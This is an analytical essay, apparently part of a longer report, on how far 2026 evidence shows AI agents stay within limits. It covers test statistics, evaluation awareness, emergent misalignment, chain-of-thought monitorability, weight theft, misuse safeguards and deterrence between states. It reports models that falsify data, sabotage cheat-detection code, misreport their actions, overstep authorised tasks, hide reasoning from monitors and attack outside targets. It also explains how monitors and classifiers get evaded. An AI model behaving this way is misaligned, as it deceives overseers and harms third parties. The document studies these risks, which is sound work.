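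Reports since October add cases but don't settle the question. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes agents that got in through third-party software. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), in December the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was looking for cloud credentials, while related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies. Such an intrusion is a failure of containment only if the agent exceeded what its operator had authorised. When a criminal sends an agent to break in, as in a separate campaign that CERT-In found in India, the agent is staying within its instructions and the problem is misuse.

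The number of genuine containment failures found could rise simply because companies are searching harder. OpenAI, for example, found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of past runs. To show that agents are overstepping their limits more often, developers would have to publish how many incidents they found, how many runs they examined, and under what conditions.

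## Judge whether tested behaviour will hold in stronger systems

Investigators could read what the agents had done in the 2026 incidents because those involved existing models, but the claim about 2028 concerns models that nobody has trained yet. Developers can test only the models they have, so they must judge how far the results apply to more capable ones. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi) that Anthropic's own 186-page report of August 2026 assesses misalignment only in present models. Before asking about future models, we need to know how much a good test result proves about the model tested.

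### What a clean test record proves

If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.3%. For any large number of clean tests n, this upper limit is about 3/n, which is why 300 clean runs gave a limit of 1% in the last section. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures in a million tasks, and lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million clean tests.

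Small samples easily miss rare failures. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model. At that rate, a test of only 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of showing no falsification (0.9983^100).

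The 0.3% limit also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 1,000 tests are 50 versions each of 20 scenarios, and the model behaves the same way in every version of a scenario, the developer has in effect run 20 tests, and the limit rises to 14%.

The calculated limit also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose 2% of real tasks are of a kind the tests leave out, and the model fails 30% of those. It will fail 6,000 times in a million tasks, twice the calculated limit. More tests of the same kind would lower that limit without revealing any of these failures.

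### GPT-6 Astra's results

OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The published differences are large.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety check that had refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target during extremely hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions left on a message board | 52% | 0% |
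| Caused unwanted outcomes in simulated office work, with the default instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Falsified data labels (Apollo Research) | 36% of 100 runs | 0.17% of 10,000 runs |
| Serious violations flagged in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI wrote the first two tests after Astra's training had ended, so Astra can't have practised on them. OpenAI developed the planted-target test after the Hugging Face incident. It had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks but had not trained Astra specifically for this test. These results are evidence that what Astra learned carries over to some new situations.

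Another hacking test, run by the UK's AISI, gave a different result. It simulated difficult security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in some runs it invented identities to deceive software developers. When AISI's instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500 runs (95% interval roughly 0.1% to 1.4%). Anyone who had seen only the planted-target test would have expected a rate near zero under both sets of instructions.

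Clear instructions helped in Apollo's test as well. When the prompt explained that inaccurate labels would cause harm, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. Developers can put such warnings in their own prompts, but they can't foresee every limit that a user assumes but doesn't mention.

The last row of the table comes from the test closest to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, Codex, and had both models redo the final step in a simulated workspace. An AI monitor checked for actions that a user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. Astra's rate is about 630 flags per million tasks, with sampling error giving a range of 430 to 880. The monitor never found either model acting as part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, the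 rate of such plans could still be as high as 55 per million tasks.

In September OpenAI revised the system card to stress that the absence of failures in these tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make test results misleading even when the tasks look realistic to people. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises half of all tests, it will misbehave in 1% of tests overall. If the next version recognises 90%, the measured rate will fall to 0.2%. Its alignment will seem to have improved fivefold, even though its behaviour in real use has not changed.

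Models now mention tests in their reasoning much more often. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate of such remarks had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites an even larger rise for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 20% to 80% over its training. At a high reasoning setting, Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Because of these rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

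A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has, so Li and colleagues measured the ability directly. They collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Each model answered up to five questions about a record, such as whether its main purpose was to get something done or to assess the AI. The record's score was the share of "test" answers.

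Li and colleagues report accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The real sessions also came from public collections, which may differ from how any one company's customers use its models.

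Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Researchers changed the safety-related behaviour of some open models by strengthening or suppressing the internal signals associated with test awareness. The evidence on Astra is more reassuring. In the Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Test awareness could therefore explain the improvement only if it didn't appear in the models' written reasoning.

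Test awareness may also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's exercises might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nobody could be hurt, the 12% overstates the danger. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they overstepped their limits. AISI is running further experiments to measure how much this belief affects Astra.

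Anthropic argues in its risk report that evaluation awareness only partly undermines alignment tests. Mowshowitz objects that it undermines them much more when a model is dangerously misaligned, which is the case that matters most. Anthropic also relies on its monitoring to catch widespread misbehaviour. Mowshowitz replies that Claude had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, and that Anthropic found out only when the events at OpenAI prompted a review. I think he is right about the limits of alignment tests, because a misaligned model has the most to gain from passing them. Anthropic's evidence that current models are poor at acting covertly is still useful, but it also comes largely from tests.

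### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also change a model's behaviour in areas that nobody thinks to test. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. They asked the trained model about unrelated subjects. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost none. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

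When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared, although the code was the same. The original model therefore seems to have learned something broader from the apparent intent behind the code. In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. It was misaligned only when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

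In November 2025, Anthropic reported a similar effect in more realistic conditions. It gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that allowed such cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests of other kinds of misalignment. In 12% of runs of one test, it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. Ordinary safety training on chats made it behave well in chats, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.

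Anthropic also found that telling the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the broader misalignment by 75–90%, although the model still cheated. This remedy works only if developers know that a model can cheat on a training task. As models get better at finding loopholes, developers are likely to miss more of them.

The effect is uneven and may be partly predictable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Developers might one day use such predictions to choose what to test, but this is still far from forecasting how a new generation of models will behave.

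### Reasoning that is harder to read

Monitors can catch misbehaviour that tests miss. Most read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is especially useful when the model's actions are ambiguous. For example, a model that does poorly on a safety test may lack the ability or may be failing deliberately, and only its reasoning is likely to show which.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. To measure this, OpenAI had a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The score is the share of cases the monitor catches when the behaviour occurred, multiplied by the share it clears when the behaviour did not occur. For example, rates of 90% and 80% would give a score of 0.72.

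Astra scored lower than Sol when the monitor saw only the reasoning, and generally also when it saw both reasoning and actions. This was mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. Much of the gap closed when its reasoning was as long as Sol's, but not in a test of destructive actions. When the monitor saw only actions, Astra scored higher than Sol, partly because in one task where both models leaked confidential figures, Astra hid them more clumsily and was easier to catch.

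Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning than Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI asked the models to solve problems while following an arbitrary rule about the reasoning text, such as alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (fragments of text), Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described a sunlit desk and still answered correctly. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to.

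OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. If that is right, harmful tasks that need long reasoning should still leave readable evidence. But the range of tasks Astra can do without writing anything down has grown, and AISI's results suggest that the length of these tasks may have increased about tenfold. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical reading on the forum LessWrong, also calls OpenAI's confidence about hidden reasoning unjustified.

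This weakens some of the evidence that Astra is better aligned. OpenAI identified violations in the Codex simulation by judging the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. If the monitor had caught 90% of Sol's violations but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. Such a large difference in detection rates would be surprising, and several other tests in the table score actions directly, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is less certain than the number of flags suggests.

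OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra's control over its reasoning increased. The company is fairly confident that it did not cause the change by directly rewarding or penalising the reasoning text, and quite confident that Astra's new architecture did not cause it either. That architecture reportedly uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing any text. The experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried mainly that other companies might follow OpenAI and take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

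*Astra is hard to monitor*, another LessWrong commentary, predicts that reading the chain of thought will very probably stop serving its present purpose within a year. OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that alignment carries over, but it hasn't specified the limit. It is studying alternatives, including monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its words.

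### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The improvement from Sol to Astra did not continue. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its alignment standards. Rai (2026), drawing on The Wall Street Journal, writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model did not accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them first.

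The new model was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Such persistence makes an agent useful but can also lead it to ignore a refusal. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a difficult balance between pushing through obstacles and staying within limits.

Serious flags roughly halved from Sol to Astra. Another halving would have given GPT-6.1 about 290 per million coding tasks. OpenAI hasn't published the actual rate, but the model's deception increased. A forecaster who extended the earlier improvement just one model ahead would have got even the direction wrong.

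The episode also counts in favour of testing, because OpenAI found the problem before release. However, this model misbehaved openly enough for ordinary tests to detect it, and a model that concealed its faults would not. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI plans to look for the cause and retrain the same base model, using reinforcement learning to reward better behaviour. If the retrained model passes, OpenAI will have to establish whether it has learned to stay within its limits in general or only during tests.

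### Whether alignment could fail abruptly

GPT-6.1 Astra was a modest setback. Some researchers expect a much more sudden failure once AI becomes capable enough. Soares called this the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that some AI will eventually become good at fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, and that its alignment will not keep up.

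His argument depends on a difference between how systems acquire abilities and how they acquire goals. Many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about thinking accurately, because those lessons work everywhere. Nothing comparable leads a system to adopt the goals its developers prefer, since accurate thinking serves any goal. A more capable system will also infer that being shut down would prevent it from achieving its goals, so training that made a weaker system accept shutdown may stop working.

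Soares compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, and this left humans with appetites for food and sex that usually led to more children. When humans became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they kept those appetites and invented contraception rather than making reproduction their goal.

On this view, good results from today's models are weak evidence. Soares predicted that early systems would do better and better on alignment tests and create a false sense of security. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a model's alignment will fail at higher capability, and that a model without this flaw would certainly pass its tests. If a flawed model would have a 5% chance of passing, a pass should lower your estimate to 0.6%. If it would have an 80% chance, a pass should lower your estimate only to 8%. Soares thinks the second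 case is much closer to the truth.

He accepts that this makes his view hard to test in time. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn. But he doesn't say which levels, so nobody can tell whether Astra has passed one.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a more hopeful assumption, which it calls approximate continuity. If compute and research effort increase smoothly, general capabilities should not make large jumps. Developers can then test their methods on each model, find mistaken assumptions, and correct them before the next model. The methods need to work only for somewhat stronger systems, with a safety margin.

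Mowshowitz calls this assumption "scary as all hell" in *On Google's Safety Plan*. Google's plan concedes that a single leap from chatbots to an AI that made all human work obsolete would very likely bring a major problem that nobody had foreseen, but says that progress so far doesn't look like that.

Critics of Soares have mostly attacked the comparison with evolution. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope argues that the human leap had causes specific to evolution. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so human abilities grew explosively once culture let people pass on what they had learned. AI developers already preserve and reuse what their systems learn, so he expects no similar leap. Beren Millidge goes further, arguing that alignment is likely to generalise better than capabilities, partly because judging whether an outcome is good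 is easier than bringing it about.

Defenders reply that Soares's case doesn't rest on the comparison. *Sharp Left Turn* describes it as a claim about a specific mechanism by which training could produce general abilities, not just an observation that abilities have so far spread further than alignment. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. People who picture an AI learning under constant human correction are more hopeful than those who picture one acting and learning by itself. The review is mostly pessimistic.

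The evidence from 2026 favours continuity in general capability, because the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen fairly steadily since 2024. The evidence for continuity is weaker for the properties that safety depends on. Control over reasoning, for example, rose from 1.7% to 16.1% to 60.9% across three models. Such a property can change sharply in one generation while the average of many benchmarks stays on trend. Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity could therefore be correct and still leave developers with too small a safety margin.

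Progress can also be continuous relative to compute and research but still be fast in calendar time. Suppose a developer needs three months to test a model and fix its faults. If time horizons double every four months, they will be 1.7 times as long when the fix is ready. If AI speeds up research until time horizons double every month, they will be eight times as long, and the fix will be designed for a model that is already far out of date.

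### Whether AI can help with the checking

Google DeepMind's plan therefore needs AI to speed up safety work too, as *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, a summary of the plan, explains. AI already does a large part of this work. OpenAI now uses AI models to monitor all the work that Astra does with tools.

OpenAI also uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train models against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect an agent. On OpenAI's own test, the failure rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On attacks collected by an outside company, Gray Swan, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded fell by a factor of about three, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The two tests count success differently, but the contrast suggests that automated training helps most against attacks similar to those used in training.

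AI may eventually do much of the alignment research as well. An unreleased internal model scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi. But people have to trust the results, and a misaligned model could undermine research on its own faults or corrupt its successors' training data. Anthropic's risk report considers both dangers.

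Direct tests for this are encouraging so far. AISI found no case in which Astra sabotaged safety research unprompted, and very few in which it refused to help. But Apollo's data-labelling task also simulated research, and Astra sometimes repeated its false claims when Apollo asked follow-up questions. At the rate Apollo measured, a project with 10,000 automated runs would contain about 17 with falsified data. A reviewer who rechecked a random 5% of the runs would have a 42% chance of missing all 17 (0.95^17).

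## Judge whether models can be kept from theft and misuse

A model that behaves well in every test can still do serious harm if a thief copies it or a customer uses it to attack someone. Developers guard against theft by securing their own computers, staff and suppliers, and against misuse with refusals and filters. Preventing misuse depends on preventing theft, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without the filters.

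### What there is to steal

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concentrates on the weights because they are the product of everything a company spent on data, chips and research. A thief who has them needs only computers to run them and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. But the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so a company can slow the copying by limiting outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them. At 1 megabyte a second, copying 2 terabytes would take 23 days, which leaves time to detect the theft. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

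A written training method could get past the same limit in under a second. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a company's methods are spread across its code, documents, messages and people's memories. Someone can pass on a valuable method in a short conversation. They recommend compartmentalization, in which each person sees only the part of the work they need. The higher levels of protection also include isolated buildings and limits on travel and remote work, which few researchers would welcome.

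A competitor can also learn from a stronger model without breaking in, by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. This is called distillation. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six China-based companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). China rejects such claims. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) explains that blocking suspicious accounts doesn't solve the problem, because companies can buy logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts.

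Anthropic therefore tries to make the outputs less useful for training. It shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning, and a smaller model paraphrases the remarks Claude writes between actions. To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on real transcripts. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, says the defences clearly reduced what the other models gained in programming and hacking, but had mixed results in biology. Anthropic calls them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

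### RAND's five security levels

RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins, and asked experts which attackers could use each one. It then set out five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
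|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Limits on output speed built into the hardware; four layers |
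| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not serving customers; eight layers |

SL4 is meant to protect against states' standard operations, and SL5 against their top-priority ones. A leading agency can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would presumably be a top-priority target, so a company that built one would need SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

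RAND's higher security levels are less certain than its lower ones. Some of its experts thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

Even a good defence may fail against a persistent attacker. A state that makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^20). An attacker can also target the least secure of the companies that have a good enough model.

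### The level companies have reached

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). Anthropic responded that stopping advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and OpenAI said it used multiple layers of protection (ProtoThema, *No one is safe*, 2026).

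Anthropic had already acknowledged in August that its protections aim to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several unknown flaws. It added that no frontier developer met the higher standard of stopping those attackers. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading companies at about SL3. The AI Futures Project rated them lower in August, but only because it counted the companies' own AI agents as a threat. None of these assessments puts either company at SL4.

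AI companies' plans to improve their security have been modest. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights against states, and that Anthropic didn't seem on track to do so in time. Google DeepMind planned no security above SL4, and AI Lab Watch reports that it reserved SL4 for AI that has largely replaced human researchers.

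In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic now aims to complete a strong majority of its listed key security improvements by July 1, 2027. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype and planned to run models in isolated environments soon, though it had not given the same attention to physical security. In the same document, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, several months before that deadline.

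### Whether China could steal a SAR

Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the training recipe for any SAR built soon, and maybe its weights too. The claim about the recipe is well supported, partly because methods are harder to contain than weights. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* also describes two precedents. In 2023 an intruder into OpenAI's internal messaging system exposed details of its designs, and in 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets.

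"Maybe" also seems the right answer to whether the weights can be kept from theft. A company at SL3 has not prepared for a serious operation by a state, but no state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model. RAND counts one definite and one arguable leak of a top model, but those models came from Meta and Mistral, which had shared them with outsiders. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence of safety, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

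Stealing a SAR would not give China the chips to run it at the same scale. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts US computing power at roughly 16 times China's. The formula used earlier for the speed of research has two inputs, labour and experiments. Once AI does all the work, chips determine both, because they run the AI researchers as well as their experiments. China would then have one sixteenth of each input and do research at one sixteenth of the speed, whatever the relative importance of the two.

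The real gap could be smaller, because China could concentrate its chips on one project while American companies divide theirs. Hacking or weapons research might need far fewer chips than a race to improve AI, so the theft would be dangerous even if China could not keep up with the American company.

### OpenAI's thresholds for hacking

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can break into even very well-defended systems largely by itself.

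On February 5, 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High, which it did as a precaution. Just under seven months later, on September 1, it placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical. If OpenAI had needed seven months to design and test safeguards for High, they would have been out of date by the time they were ready.

OpenAI handled the risk by reserving Astra's full hacking abilities for vetted users, and Anthropic does much the same. Its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 blocks more requests and only invited organisations can use Mythos 5.

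That control has already failed at least once. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key that gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never reached the weights.

Users can also split an attack into requests that each look harmless. Anthropic has caught several attacks only by comparing many requests over time, so it plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. Customers who chose Anthropic because it would keep none of their data may object. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes hacking operations in which suspected state groups, criminals and political activists have already used Claude.

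### Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has two levels in this area, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 when it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 when it can significantly help more capable attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic's most powerful models had reached CB-1 by February 2026. In August, the company rated the risk from the more advanced weapons low, but with substantial uncertainty.

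The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, programs that read conversations and block dangerous ones. For 11 months, until April 2026, they did not run on any conversations with the outside workers who rated Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's admission that many of the vendors who vetted these workers could not have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors".

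The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the records of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later had a model search the stored conversations, and the search found no evidence of worrying misuse. The company also argues that serious help with a biological weapon would take weeks of repeated conversations. Even so, a safeguard that does well in tests can fail to protect anyone if nobody checks that it is running.

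Automated testing may make the classifiers stronger. Anthropic built an AI system that searches for ways past them and compared it with people competing for rewards. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the people had taken weeks or months. An attacker with a similar system could search just as fast, although Anthropic could close any accounts it noticed doing this.

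### What the trial with novices showed

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with real laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the study randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with only the internet. The tasks resembled the steps used to build a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

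Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a success rate about 9 percentage points lower with AI to one about 6 points higher. Even if AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though these differences could be due to chance.

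The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is weak evidence about later models, which are much more capable and can guide someone through longer tasks. It also tested beginners, so it didn't measure how much AI would help the expert-backed teams that CB-2 concerns.

### How long a safeguard restricts an ability

A safeguard on a closed model restricts an ability only until people can get it elsewhere. Suppose a company releases a model with a new hacking ability and blocks the public from using that ability. If open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones by four months, the block is effective for about four months. After that, anyone with enough hardware can run an open model and train it not to refuse.

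| Assumption | How long the block restricts the ability |
|---|---|
| Open models trail by 4 months | 4 months |
| Open models trail by 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Open models trail by 4 months on benchmarks but are really 5 ECI points weaker than they look | 8.3 months |
| A thief publishes the closed model's weights after one month | 1 month |

The second row uses 80,000 Hours' estimate for China's best models, most of which are open. The third row converts 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into 4.3 months, at a rate of 14 points a year. Such a weakness is plausible because a DeepSeek model did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 than on the older ARC puzzles.

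Open models may also lag by more or less than the average in a particular ability. They could catch up quickly in hacking, where a program can check the results, and slowly in laboratory biology. The blogger at ai.rud.is already considers the open model GLM 5.3 as capable as Mythos 5, but offers no test results. If he is right, restricting Mythos 5 achieves very little.

The lag could also grow. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* predicts that Chinese companies will stop publishing the weights of their best models fairly soon, because free hacking tools would endanger China as well. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Chinese officials met Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting access. Such restrictions would slow the spread of dangerous abilities to criminals, but the Chinese government could still use the models.

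A four-month block can still be worth having, because each new model brings new abilities to restrict. If time horizons double every four months, models with blocked abilities can always handle tasks twice as long as open models can. The block also gives defenders four months to prepare.

### The defenders' case

A model that can find a flaw and write an attack can often also write the fix. *AI Security Policy* (ekr, 2026) calls AI models a powerful dual-use tool in cybersecurity. Defenders have some advantages: they can read their own source code, one fix protects every customer who installs it, and they can get the best models first. For example, Anthropic held Mythos 5 back from general release and gave it to organisations that secure critical software, through its Project Glasswing programme.

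The flaws AI finds in software must also be repaired, and users must install the repairs. Suppose a program has 100 unknown flaws, and its maker uses AI to find and repair 90 of them. A customer who installs the update has 10 flaws left. One who doesn't still has all 100, and attackers can study the update to learn where 90 of them are. RAND cites a breach at the password manager LastPass that began with a flaw whose repair had been available for more than two years. AI will therefore help defenders most if it also speeds up testing and installing repairs, especially at hospitals and utilities with few security staff.

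Tight access rules can keep models from defenders who need them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* lists defenders, governments and independent evaluators as the three groups whose access to restricted models must be settled. A small group of vetted users can protect widely used software, but it can't include every organisation that needs to check its own systems.

Some damage can't be repaired afterwards. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Companies can switch to stronger encryption, but that won't protect messages that foreign intelligence services may already have collected in the hope of reading them later. Defence is also harder in biology than in software. AI might help design a vaccine in days, but people would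 still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of others.

### Rivalry and deterrence between states

Better security costs money and slows research, so a company or country in a race has a reason to put it off. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain the race. They expect no great power would let a rival build an AI that gave it lasting dominance. A threatened state would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps with strikes on data centres. Each side would know this and hold back. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

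Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) rests on the realistic premise that states will act to stop a rival from pulling ahead, and data centres are large, fixed targets. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM it must attack first, over an AI system its rival has not finished building, and the rival may respond with war.

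Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may not be able to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. Suppose 2% of large projects are near a decisive breakthrough, and spies raise an alarm over 80% of those and 10% of the others. Only 14% of the alarms would be correct (0.016 / 0.114), so most sabotage based on them would hit projects that posed no immediate threat. Faster AI research would also leave states less time to check each alarm.

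Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect information. That is reasonable, since a government may hold back even if it thinks sabotage is only fairly likely. But the sabotage still has to be practical to carry out. As training runs outgrow single sites, an attacker would have to disable several data centres at once, and copies of a finished model could survive elsewhere.

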